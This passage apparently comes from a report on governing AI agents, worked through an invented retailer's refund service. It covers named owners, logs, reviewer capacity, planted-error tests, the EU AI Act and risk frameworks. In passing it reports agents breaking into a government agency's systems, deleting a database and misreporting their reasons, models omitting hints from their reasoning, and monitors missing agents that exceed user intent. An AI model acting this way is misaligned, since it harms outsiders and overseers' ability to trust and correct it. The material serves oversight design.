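OpenAI could establish the cause fairly well because it had records of the agent's run. Its statement that the models "took actions we did not intend" is about authority. The company failed on answerability for a month, because people there knew what had happened but nobody made sure that the agency knew. This was probably not for lack of technical skill, since the company had found one break-in among what it described as billions of runs.

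In November the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review. It plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for not reporting incidents "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The review also suggested a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. These are still plans, and under the published recommendations officials would consider reporting deadlines, with no rule or start date set (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026).

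### Naming an owner who can stop the agent

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks* advises organisations to make a named executive accountable for the risks of the organisation's own use of AI. That executive can't follow every refund an agent issues, so each service also needs an owner closer to the work. The owner should be one person, because it is hard to hold any one member of a committee responsible.

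The retailer has three candidates. The head of IT knows how to switch the agents off but not whether a customer is owed money. The head of finance controls the account but has an interest in keeping refunds low. The retailer chooses the head of customer service, whose staff know the published terms and hear the complaints. She also has an interest, because she decided that refusals needed no review, which is a reason to have someone else check her figures now and then.

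She needs the power to stop all four agents without asking anyone. If she first has to spend two hours finding an IT administrator, a runaway payment agent working at its limit of 150 refunds an hour can send another €30,000. The retailer should run a drill to time how long it takes her to stop the agents. She works about 40 hours a week and the agents run for all 168, so a deputy or a duty engineer needs the same power for the other 128.

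### Separate identities and logs that record authority

Each agent gets its own account, and each running copy gets its own number, so the owner can block the payment agent without blocking the clerks. The account should close when the service ends. It should also stop working if the owner leaves the company and no one has taken over from her, so that the company doesn't collect agents that no one is responsible for.

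Every log entry should record which copy of the agent acted, what it did, for which case, which versions of the model and policy file it used, and on whose authority it acted. For a €45 refund, the authority is the head of finance's standing rule for claims of up to €100. For a €240 refund, the authority is the reviewer's approval, recorded with her name and the time. If one agent passes work to another, the entry should still include the original authority. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe a scheme called ARIA, which records each such transfer as a separate link that others can verify cryptographically.

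The agents must not be able to change or delete the logs. Somebody outside the service should compare the logs with the bank statement every day. If the bank shows 1,742 payments and the log 1,698, nobody knows who authorized the other 44. This comparison would also reveal that a log had stopped recording, a failure that went unnoticed for months at OpenAI. The logs contain customers' messages and personal data, so the retailer needs to set a deletion date late enough to cover likely disputes.

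A complete log shows what the agent received and did, but not why the model decided as it did. The agent's own account of its reasons may be wrong, as the Replit case suggests.

### A decision table for the refund service

A decision table records who may take each decision, who has to agree first and who answers for it. The retailer fills it in before the agents start work:

| Decision | Who takes it | Who must agree first | Who answers for it |
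|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a claim of up to €100 | Payment agent | Nobody | Owner |
| Pay a larger claim | Payment agent | Reviewer | Owner, and the reviewer for errors she could have seen |
| Refuse a claim | Policy agent | Nobody, but the customer can ask for a person | Owner |
| Reply to a safety complaint | Trained staff only | Nobody | Head of product safety |
| Change the policy file | Clerk in customer service | A colleague who compares it with the published terms | Owner |
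| Install a new model version | Head of IT | Owner, after a test on old claims | Head of IT |
| Raise a payment limit | Head of finance | Owner | Head of finance |
| Stop all four agents | Owner, deputy or duty engineer | Nobody | Whoever stopped them, by explaining why |
| Turn down a control the owner has asked for | Managing director | Nobody | Managing director |

No agent appears in the last column, because an agent can't reliably explain itself, pay compensation or change the company's rules. The reviewer answers only for errors she could have seen. If she had one minute per claim and no access to the order record, the owner answers for the errors she missed as a result. Any decision missing from the table goes to the owner, who then adds a row for it.

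With this table, the wrong return window would have reached customers only if two people had missed it. Even then, the owner would have known from the first complaint that she had to deal with the refusals, without waiting a week for three departments to trace the number. The table wouldn't have helped with the flatmate's purchases, because no row covers the combination of steps. To catch problems like this, the owner has to read a sample of complete cases, from the customer's message to the final letter.

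### A duty to notify

The owner can stop agents only within the company, as Reid and colleagues point out. Services Australia couldn't switch off OpenAI's agent. By the time OpenAI discovered the break-in, the run was long over, and the only useful step left was to warn the agency.

The retailer should therefore decide in advance whom the owner has to tell and by when. EU data protection law gives a company 72 hours after it becomes aware of a personal data breach to inform the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The retailer could adopt the same deadline for any harm its agents do to outsiders. If OpenAI had followed such a rule from 12 August, Services Australia would have known by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The rule would not have shortened the 55 days before 12 August, which depended on how quickly OpenAI looked through its records.

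The deadline for the notice should run from when someone at the company has good reason to believe that an agent caused harm. If it runs from the end of the investigation, an owner can delay the notice by continuing to investigate. The first notice can be incomplete, but it should state plainly that the company's own agent was involved. It should go to a person who confirms receipt, and if nobody confirms within a working day, the owner should telephone. For wrong refusals, the owner should write to all 1,800 customers, including those who never complained. The owner should also notify the insurer.

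### Is the owner just a scapegoat?

Elish's work suggests an objection to naming an owner for an agent. A company can give the role to a junior manager who has no power over IT or finance, then dismiss her after the first accident. The public sees someone take responsibility, while the people who set the targets and the budget keep their positions. Companies would probably be tempted to do this because it is cheaper than changing how the service works.

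The philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens (2015) proposed a more careful version of the idea, in which a military commander could accept in advance the blame and punishment for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Maximilian Kiener rejects this in *Can we Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022). He argues that people can make themselves answerable for harm that an AI system causes, even after it has happened, but that this doesn't make them liable to blame. His distinction suits the retailer. By accepting the role, the head of customer service agrees to explain and correct wrong refusals, but blame still depends on what she knew and could have done.

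The driving experiments support the objection that hardly anyone keeps these apart after a scandal. The written table, particularly its last row, gives some protection. Suppose the owner asks for a daily check of 100 refusals, which at one minute each would cost about €47 a day, and the managing director turns it down in writing. If the wrong file then goes unnoticed for five days, the managing director answers for the missing check. Without that record, people are likely to disagree about what was said.

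To find out whether an agent's owner has real power, an assessor can ask whether she has ever stopped an agent or blocked a new version, and what happened to her afterwards. If her bonus was cut because she stopped the service over a false alarm, she will wait longer next time, when the alarm may be real. An owner who has never refused anything may simply have a good service, so the assessor should also ask the developers whether they would switch it off if she told them to on the first day of the Christmas sales.

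## Testing whether people can still oversee the agent

An owner who can switch off the agents still needs someone to notice when they go wrong. At the invented retailer, this is mostly the job of one reviewer, who approves refunds above €100. Nobody has checked how many of the agents' mistakes she catches.

*VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that companies have to test like any other. Review can fail because of automation bias, too much work, missing information or an approval step in the wrong place. The retailer's approval step is already misplaced, because refusals never reach the reviewer.

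### What a person needs to oversee an agent

A person can oversee an agent only if she can see what it does, has the understanding and time to judge it, and can stop the agent or undo its work. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied 695 publicly reported incidents in which agents harmed the people who used or encountered them. What people could know, see, stop and undo depended on how much the agent did between points of human involvement, which the company chooses when it sets up the agent. A user may therefore be able to control a model in one setup but not in another, even when the task is the same.

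At SaaStr, Lemkin learned of the deletion only afterwards, but he could undo it. The customers who lost access to Amazon's Cost Explorer had never dealt with the agent and could do nothing. Wang and colleagues also found cases in which people had stopped supervising an agent while it was still working well. The study's sources rarely describe in detail what the people involved saw or did, so it is better evidence that such failures happen than of how often they do.

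The retailer's reviewer knows the published terms and can refuse a payment, but she can't stop the agents herself. She sees only the agents' summary of each claim unless she opens the order record. Whether she has enough time can be calculated.

### Fifteen hours of work in a six-hour day

To check a large refund properly, the reviewer has to read the customer's message, look at the photos and the order, and compare the claim with the terms. If this takes three minutes, checking 300 claims a day would take 15 hours. She has six hours a day for reviews, which leaves 72 seconds per claim. The retailer has one reviewer and would need two and a half.

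If she insists on three minutes per claim, she finishes 120 claims a day and leaves 180, so 900 customers are waiting by the end of the week. They will complain, but customers who receive money they aren't owed usually won't, so her managers will hear much more about slow reviews than about careless ones. If claims double after Christmas, she will have 36 seconds for each to get through them all.

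*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) proposes a general version of this sum, based on the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's principle that a regulator needs at least as many different responses as there are disturbances to handle. The reviewers' capacity, multiplied by the effect of any tools that extend it, must match the range of things the agents do at the busiest time. The paper calls oversight that fails this condition "ceremonial". A company should start with the minutes, because they are easier to measure than the range of an agent's behaviour.

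When software projects produce more work than reviewers can handle, a smaller share of it gets reviewed. Programmers submit changes as pull requests, which a colleague normally checks before they become part of the program. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI, and this share hardly changed. Among the contributors who automated most heavily, the share of changes reviewed by people fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

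*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects had no recorded review, and that agents wrote 72% of the review comments on the sampled changes. Some of the changes with no recorded review may still have been read carefully, since a maintainer can read a change without leaving a comment. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that when people worked with AI, projects approved changes from outsiders to the code faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. The opposite is true of changes people write alone.

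### Why a good machine makes a poor supervisor

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why it is hard to supervise automated industrial plants. Designers automate a process because they consider human operators unreliable, then leave the operators whatever tasks they couldn't automate. Operators have to watch a process that nearly always runs well, although people can't watch closely for more than about half an hour when little happens. When something unusual occurs, operators have to take over a task they no longer practise. If the computer decides faster than they can, they can't check its decisions as it makes them. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training, because operators so rarely have to step in.

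Recent studies support her point about skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI. Before the centres introduced an AI system that points out suspicious growths, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients. After they had got used to the AI, they found one in 22.4% of patients when working without it. The study was observational, so the two groups of patients may have differed in other ways.

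Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised trial on learning in which 52 software developers worked with an unfamiliar programming library, some with an AI assistant and some without. In a test afterwards, the group with AI scored 50% on average and the other group 67%. The retailer could face the same problem when it replaces its reviewer. Her successor will never have decided hundreds of claims by hand, so may not recognise a suspicious one.

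Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 about using its agent Claude Code. They expressed both hope and concern, and some feared losing the skills they need to check the agent's work. These are impressions rather than measurements, but they come from people who use coding agents all day.

### Agreeing with the machine

In a review of earlier research, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error caused by automation bias. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the machine didn't flag. The retailer's reviewer makes an error of commission if she approves a €240 refund because the agent wrongly recommends it. She may make an error of omission if the customer also mentioned a scorched plug and the agent's summary left it out.

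According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military and attributed over-reliance to how people divide their limited attention. They also concluded that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that training and instructions don't prevent it.

Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested this with a language model. They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained to use AI, six written cases with suggestions from GPT-4o. One group received only correct suggestions, while the other received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The doctors were free to ignore the suggestions. The group with correct suggestions scored 84.9%, and the group with errors scored 73.3%.

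Adding a person also doesn't guarantee a better decision than the AI would make alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several trials with doctors. In one, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a 2026 trial, doctors with AI did better than doctors with conventional resources, but did not reliably beat the AI alone. A refund reviewer may add more than a doctor reading a written case because she has information the agents lack, such as what a customer said on the phone, but the retailer still has to measure whether she does.

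Changing the reviewer's screen may help. *Trusting the Tool* reports that people rely less on a machine if they have to decide before they see its answer. Explanations can make people rely on it more, and they reduce over-reliance only when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task. The retailer could therefore show the reviewer the customer's message, the order and the terms, and reveal the agents' recommendation only after she has decided, but she would need more than 72 seconds per claim.

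### Asking for approval again and again

Claude Code normally asks its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93% of these requests and that over time they stop paying close attention, which it calls approval fatigue.

The 93% doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the agent's requests are probably reasonable. If the retailer's agents handle 96% of claims correctly, a perfect reviewer would approve about 96% of them, while one who approves everything without looking would approve 100%. These rates are so close that a manager could easily mistake one reviewer for the other.

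*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a reviewer's attention as a limited supply that every approval request uses up. In this model, extra requests improve safety only up to a point and then reduce it. No reviewers took part in the study, so the result is a reason to test people, but it doesn't include a number that a company could use.

Users' behaviour over time provides better evidence. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions with its agent and models. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between one user message and the next), compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that they had not simply stopped caring.

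Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each step and watch for trouble instead. This is plausible, since the most common reason for interrupting was to correct the agent or supply missing information (32%). But 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to go on alone. The study also didn't count the harmful actions that users failed to stop. Some users may have stopped approving each step only because they disliked the default setting. Anthropic sells the agent, and it used its own model to classify the data.

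The result may not carry over to refunds. A programmer knows her own project and can run the program to see whether it works, whereas the retailer's reviewer sees 300 claims a day from strangers and gets no error message when she approves a wrong one.

### Work that nobody can follow

Long tasks make it harder to see what an agent has done. Between October 2025 and January 2026, Claude Code's longest turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Whoever approves the result either checks every step or relies on the agent's summary. On Anthropic's developer interface, people were involved in 87% of actions in the simplest tasks but only 67% in the most complex ones, where mistakes are probably hardest to spot.

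Reading the agent's written reasoning can't fully replace checking its work. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) put hints to the answer into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time. DeepSeek's R1 mentioned the hints it used 39% of the time. Current models may do better, but a reviewer can't tell from the text alone what it leaves out.

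The retailer's reviewer, for example, would find the ambiguous delivery date only in the customer's original message. Anthropic designed the automatic check in auto mode to address a similar problem. The check receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

### Twice the code and no more reversals

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one software company and found only part of the pattern that the evidence so far suggests, in which agents produce more work than people can check, reviewers become superficial, and more mistakes get through.

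In June 2025, the company's technology chief told the engineers to double their output with AI within a year. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers went from an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The total number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so the load per reviewer doubled.

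| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a human reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Despite this, the share of changes that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers didn't make unusually many bug fixes in the one or two weeks after their AI-written changes. If human review had been the main barrier against bad code, both numbers should have risen.

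This counts against the claim that less human review quickly leads to worse results. Automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or human reviews may never have stopped many of the faults that lead to reversals. The models and the developers' skill in using them may also have improved. The study can't separate these explanations. People who still reviewed AI-written changes don't seem to have been careless, since those changes received about 9% more human comments than others of similar size and took about 20% longer to get through review.

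But a reversal happens only after someone notices a problem and decides to undo the change. The figures therefore don't include a security hole that nobody finds for two years, or code that works but that nobody understands. He and colleagues make a similar point about defects, incidents and maintenance costs. Reversals per developer did rise, though more slowly than the number of changes. The company was also a favourable case, with many new projects and no limits on spending for AI tools.

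The result is even less informative about refunds. Bad code often fails a test or causes a problem that users complain about, but wrong refunds are seldom discovered that way. The retailer could therefore record very few reversed refunds even if its reviewer missed half the errors.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest duties to high-risk AI systems, including many that companies use to select job applicants or assess people's credit. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system safely, and remain aware of automation bias.

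The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if it may present a serious risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. A company that builds a high-risk system for its own use has the duties of both provider and deployer.

None of these duties applies yet. They were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. Some writing from this summer, including *The CASE Framework*, still gives the old date. Systems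 already in use on the new dates are generally exempt until their design is significantly changed, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

A refund service isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the retailer could run its four agents without meeting these duties. It would probably have to meet them if it used an agent to sort job applications.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies call for. He argued that these policies can do harm, because they make a faulty system look safe and let the institution blame the person who was supposed to catch the error. Green proposed that an institution should have to show evidence that its form of oversight works before it uses the system.

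The AI Act is partly open to this criticism. Reviewers can be aware of automation bias and still fall for it, and the doctors in Pakistan made more mistakes despite their training in AI. A provider also can't know whether the deployer gives its reviewer three minutes or 72 seconds. "Necessary support" in Article 26 could include enough time, but the article sets no minimum. A company could appoint a trained reviewer, install a stop button, keep the logs and still miss half the errors, because neither article requires it to measure how many the reviewer catches.

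The duties still have some value, because without them some companies would have no reviewer at all. A reviewer with a legal right to authority and support can also make a stronger case for more time. The word "effectively" in Article 14 gives a regulator some basis for asking whether the oversight works, and a planted-error test is a direct way to find out.

### The planted-error test

In a planted-error test, staff put claims with known errors into the reviewer's queue and count how many she catches. The retailer prepares 20 false refund recommendations that appear to come from the agents, four for each of five kinds of error, and adds two a day for ten working days. The real claims contain about 12 wrong decisions a day, so two more hardly change what she sees. Adding all 20 in one morning would make errors unusually common, which might make her more alert.

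The payment system must recognise the test claims and block them even if she approves them. She should know that the retailer runs such tests but not which claims belong to them. The result should not affect her pay, because a reviewer who fears the test can protect herself by rejecting every doubtful claim. The retailer should also count how many correct refunds she stops, because someone who rejected everything would catch all 20 errors.

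Suppose the reviewer catches 11 of the 20 errors, or 55%. The sample is small, so the 95% interval runs from about 34% to 74%, but even at 74% the approval step would miss about a quarter of the errors. If the 55% holds for real claims, about five of the 12 wrong decisions a day get past her. Using the ends of the interval, the number is between three and eight.

A larger test would narrow the range. If she caught 55 of 100 planted errors, the interval would be about 45% to 64%. Planting 100 errors at two a day would take ten weeks, and the agents might be running a new model version by then. The retailer could instead repeat the 20-error test every few months and after every major change.

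The kinds of error matter as much as the total:

| Planted error | Caught |
|---|---|
| Refund exceeds the price of the order | 4 of 4 |
| Same claim already paid | 3 of 4 |
| Return after the deadline | 3 of 4 |
| Wrong delivery date in the agents' summary | 1 of 4 |
| Photo shows a different product | 0 of 4 |

She did worst on errors she could find only by opening the original message or photo, so the likely remedy is to show both on her main screen. But four cases of each kind are too few to be sure. Even if she normally caught almost 50% of photo errors, she could have missed all four by chance.

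The test covers only errors that someone thought to plant. It also measures the reviewer under the conditions of those two weeks, so the retailer should run one round in the busy period after Christmas. Staff should give her an outdated policy file at least once to see whether she notices that it contradicts the published terms.

### Where to spend the reviewers' time

If the test shows that the reviewer misses too much, telling her to concentrate harder won't help much, but the retailer can change what it asks people to check. The table compares five options, again with invented figures. Checking a large refund takes three minutes, and any other decision takes one. Deciding a claim without the agents takes three minutes whatever its size, because a person has to do all the work.

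| Choice | Staff time a day | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every decision beforehand | 43 hours | Errors that tired reviewers wave through |
| A person checks only the riskiest 120 of the large refunds | 6 hours | Errors in claims that the risk rule rates as safe |
| A person checks 100 random decisions afterwards | 2.2 hours | Most rare errors, and payments already gone |
| A program checks everything and people look at the 100 or so claims it stops | 2.2 hours | Errors that the program shares with the agents |
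| People decide 20 ordinary claims a day without the agents | 1 hour | Errors in nearly all the other claims |

Having people approve every decision would at least cover the refusals, but it would take about seven reviewers. Each would face hundreds of nearly identical decisions a day, and approval fatigue sets in under those conditions.

Checking by risk works only if the rule that picks the claims finds enough of the wrong decisions. Suppose a second planted-error test shows that the reviewer catches 85% of errors when she has three minutes per claim. If her 120 claims include 9 of the day's 12 wrong decisions, she catches seven or eight, compared with six or seven when she rushed through all 300 claims. If they include only seven, she catches about six, and the retailer is slightly worse off. A random choice of 120 claims would include about five wrong decisions. The retailer should therefore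 test the rule on old claims with known errors before relying on it.

Checking a random sample of decisions afterwards is a good way to find common-cause errors. With the wrong 14-day return window, the agents refuse about 600 claims a day, and 360 of those refusals are wrong. A person who reads just five random refusals has a 99% chance of seeing at least one wrong one. But if an error affects one decision in 500, a daily sample of 100 has only an 18% chance of including it. Customers have already received their money or their refusal by the time of the check, so it suits decisions the retailer can still correct.

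Anthropic reports that the automated check in auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true share of misses could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. The retailer's program could make the same mistake if a customer writes that someone promised her a refund on the phone. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode where the stakes are high. Auto mode does use people's attention sparingly, however. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent stops and a person has to take over.

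Having people decide some ordinary claims addresses Bainbridge's objection about lost practice. It also provides an independent comparison, because the agents can decide the same 20 claims in the test system without paying anything out. Where the decisions differ, a second person works out which was right.

Together, the last four choices take about 11 hours a day, so the retailer would need a second reviewer. It would still depend on the agents for most of its work. If the owner stops all four agents, two people who can review for 12 hours a day between them will face claims that need 100. The growing backlog alone may make her put off stopping the agents, unless the retailer has decided in advance which claims can wait and which staff from other departments know how to decide the rest.

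## Combining the four risks into one map and deciding on deployment

A second reviewer, a better policy check and a separate backup all cost money. To decide which to buy, and whether to run the refund service at all, the invented retailer has to compare the four kinds of risk in the same units. It can do this with a risk map, which lists the ways the service can cause a loss, with estimates of how often each one happens, how much it costs and who pays. Several organisations have published frameworks that a company can start from, but none of them includes these estimates.

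### What the existing frameworks cover

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It divides the work into four functions: govern (set policies and responsibilities), map (describe the system and its context), measure (test it) and manage (act on the results). The framework is strongest on responsibility inside the company. But it appeared before companies used agents widely, so it contains little about errors that pass from one agent to the next. Kurtz and Krawiecka add that the framework doesn't list the risks that come from AI systems' accounts and passwords.

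NIST began to fill these gaps in 2026. In February it started an initiative on agent standards, open-source protocols and research into agent security and identity, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and only minimal, temporary access. NIST admits that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet all ten principles, and it hasn't yet published its practice guide. Since a September executive order, the agency has written "super intelligence" instead of "AI", so anyone searching for its guidance should try both terms.

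NIST also published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) with two US security agencies, NSA and CISA. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents, though they may also apply to deployers. They deal with control incidents, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's limits or weaken human oversight. As National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out, an action caused by an attacker's hidden instructions doesn't count. The retailer's policy-file error wouldn't count either, because the agents follow the file exactly. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the practices leave the victims of rogue agents exposed.

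ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, describes how a company should manage AI, including roles, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and the division of duties with suppliers. Outside auditors can certify that a company follows it. A certificate shows that the company assesses its risks, but the company could still overlook the policy file in its assessment.

OWASP, a software security non-profit, published a list of the ten main security risks of agentic applications in December 2025. The list includes hijacked goals, misused tools, poisoned memory, cascading failures and the exploitation of people's trust in agents. It helps companies find ways an attacker could start a cascade, but it doesn't cover who pays for damage or who in the company is responsible for the agent.

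The MIT AI Risk Repository is a database of risks described in other frameworks. Its first version, in 2024, contained more than 700 risks from 43 frameworks. A company can use it to check whether its map is missing any risks, but it doesn't include how often they occur or what they cost. It is also a poor source of accident reports. Of the 62 agent failures that Telukunta and colleagues collected, 35 came from the AI Incident Database and only one from the MIT repository.

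Singapore's framework covers the most ground. The government launched it in January 2026 and called it the world's first comprehensive guide for companies deploying agents, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), draws on comments from more than 60 companies. It lists what makes an error more likely, such as a complex task or exposure to outside data, and what makes it more severe, such as write access or actions that are hard to undo. It also describes how agents' goals can conflict, as when a support agent offers refunds to settle complaints and another agent blocks them to protect revenue. IMDA recommends auditing the people who approve agents' actions by tracking how often they overrule the agent and how quickly they decide. On liability, it only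 advises companies to clarify each side's obligations in their contracts.

Two research proposals cover particular points in more detail. CASE, by Telukunta and colleagues, treats the control of single agents, groups of agents, their human supervisors and the whole fleet separately. For groups, it requires that each failure cause fewer than one further failure on average, even under the heaviest load. CAGE-1, by Sure, scores an agent in 12 areas from 0 (uncontrolled) to 4 (enforced, monitored and backed by evidence), and calls for at least 3 in high-risk areas before release. The retailer's €100 limit scores 2 if it exists only in the agent's instructions and 3 if the payment system enforces it. For human oversight, CAGE-1 examines whether approval steps are in the right places, but not how many errors the reviewers catch.

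| Framework | Spreading errors | Legal liability | Responsibility in the company | Human oversight | Evidence from use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's 2023 framework and 2026 work | Containment, little on handoffs | No | Yes | In general terms | Widely used, effect unmeasured |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Nothing specific to agents | Supplier duties only | Yes, in most detail | In general terms | Certificates for the process |
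| OWASP list | Yes, mainly from attacks | No | No | Misplaced trust only | No measured effect |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | As a category | No | As a category | As a category | A catalogue, not a procedure |
| Singapore's framework by IMDA | Yes | Contract terms only | Yes | Yes, including audits of reviewers | Company cases without loss figures |
| CASE by Telukunta and colleagues | Yes, in most detail | One EU duty | Partly | Yes, including capacity | Public records, no independent trial |
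| CAGE-1 by Sure | Partly | No | Partly | Placement of approvals | Illustrative cases only |

Nobody seems to have shown that any of these frameworks reduces losses. Singapore's framework comes closest to a test because it includes accounts from companies. The software company Dayos, for example, scored each type of internal IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it and whether a person could realistically check each step. Its agent now handles 60% of requests alone, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%. Dayos saves $121,000 a year in licence fees, but its account doesn't give the number of mistakes.

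Telukunta and colleagues scored 35 deployments from public documents, and all fell in the lowest band. But they counted anything a company hadn't disclosed as absent, and their index gives the weakest area extra weight. None of the companies had published anything about monitoring groups of agents, so the scores partly measure what companies choose to publish. The researchers call for independent trials in several organisations.

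The retailer could take its risk factors from Singapore's framework and use the OWASP list and the MIT repository to look for missing scenarios, but it has to work out the liability part on its own.

### The likelihood-severity grid

Many companies summarise risks in a coloured grid, with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. The retailer's version might look like this, with "occasional" meaning one to 12 times a year and "serious" meaning €10,000 to €100,000 per event:

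| | Minor | Serious | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Medium | High | High |
| Occasional | Low | Medium | High |
| Rare | Low | Low | Medium |

Two policy-file errors a year at €60,000 each are occasional and serious, so they are rated "medium". A €10,000 loss once a year and a €100,000 loss every month would fall in the same cell, although the second costs 120 times as much over a year.

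The grid can also put risks in the wrong order. Suppose the agents wrongly pay 12 refunds of €60 every day. Each loss is minor but frequent, so the risk gets a "medium" rating, even though it costs about €263,000 a year. An outage that costs €110,000 once a year gets a "high" rating.

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Louis Anthony Cox analysed these faults and calculated that typical grids can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, for example less than 10%. They do worst when frequent losses are small and rare losses are large, as is common in business. In one of his examples, frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1 and always add up to 0.75. The grid rates a risk "low" if both values are below 0.5, "high" if both are above, and "medium" otherwise. A risk with frequency 0.65 and severity 0.1 is "medium", with an expected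 loss of 0.065. A risk with frequency 0.4 and severity 0.35 is "low", but its expected loss is 0.14. Every "low" risk in this example has a higher expected loss than every "medium" one, so a manager would do better choosing at random than using the grid.

Cox also pointed out that people can't decide how to spend money from a rating alone, because it leaves out what each control costs and achieves. He recommended using grids cautiously rather than abandoning them. A grid can still help people in a meeting decide which risks need a closer look. Dayos's three tiers avoid some of these problems because they set how much the agent may do alone and don't rank losses.

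### Scenarios with ranges

Instead of a colour, the retailer can write a sentence or two about each way the service could fail and estimate the yearly loss:

yearly loss = events per year × days until someone notices × wrong decisions per day × cost of each

For the outdated policy file, this gives 2 × 5 × 200 × €60 = €120,000. If someone notices within a day, the loss is €24,000.

Each input needs a range and a source. The retailer can count past mistakes in the policy file's change history and see from old complaints how long they lasted. If it expects one to four errors a year, each lasting two to ten days, the yearly loss is between €24,000 and €480,000. Both extremes are unlikely, because each requires both inputs to be at their best or worst value in the same year.

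Published safety scores for models are a poor source for these frequencies. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models through four safety tests and found no evidence that the tests ranked the models alike. Agreement was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical rankings). A retailer could therefore choose a different model depending on which test it used.

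### The retailer's map

The map below describes the service as it runs now, again with invented figures. A program checks payments before they go out and catches 80% of the separate errors in them, but it reads the same policy file as the agents. Nothing checks refusals. Of the 79 separate errors a day, 20 are valid refunds that the agents refuse. The other 59 are undeserved payments, and the program misses about 12 of them.

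| Scenario | How often and how long | Yearly cost to the retailer | Yearly cost to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated policy file, agents pay late returns | 1 to 4 times, 2 to 10 days each | About €120,000 (€24,000 to €480,000) | None |
| Separate undeserved payments | 8 to 16 a day | About €263,000 (€175,000 to €350,000) | None |
| Separate wrong refusals | 10 to 30 a day | About €22,000 (€11,000 to €33,000) | About €416,000 in unpaid refunds |
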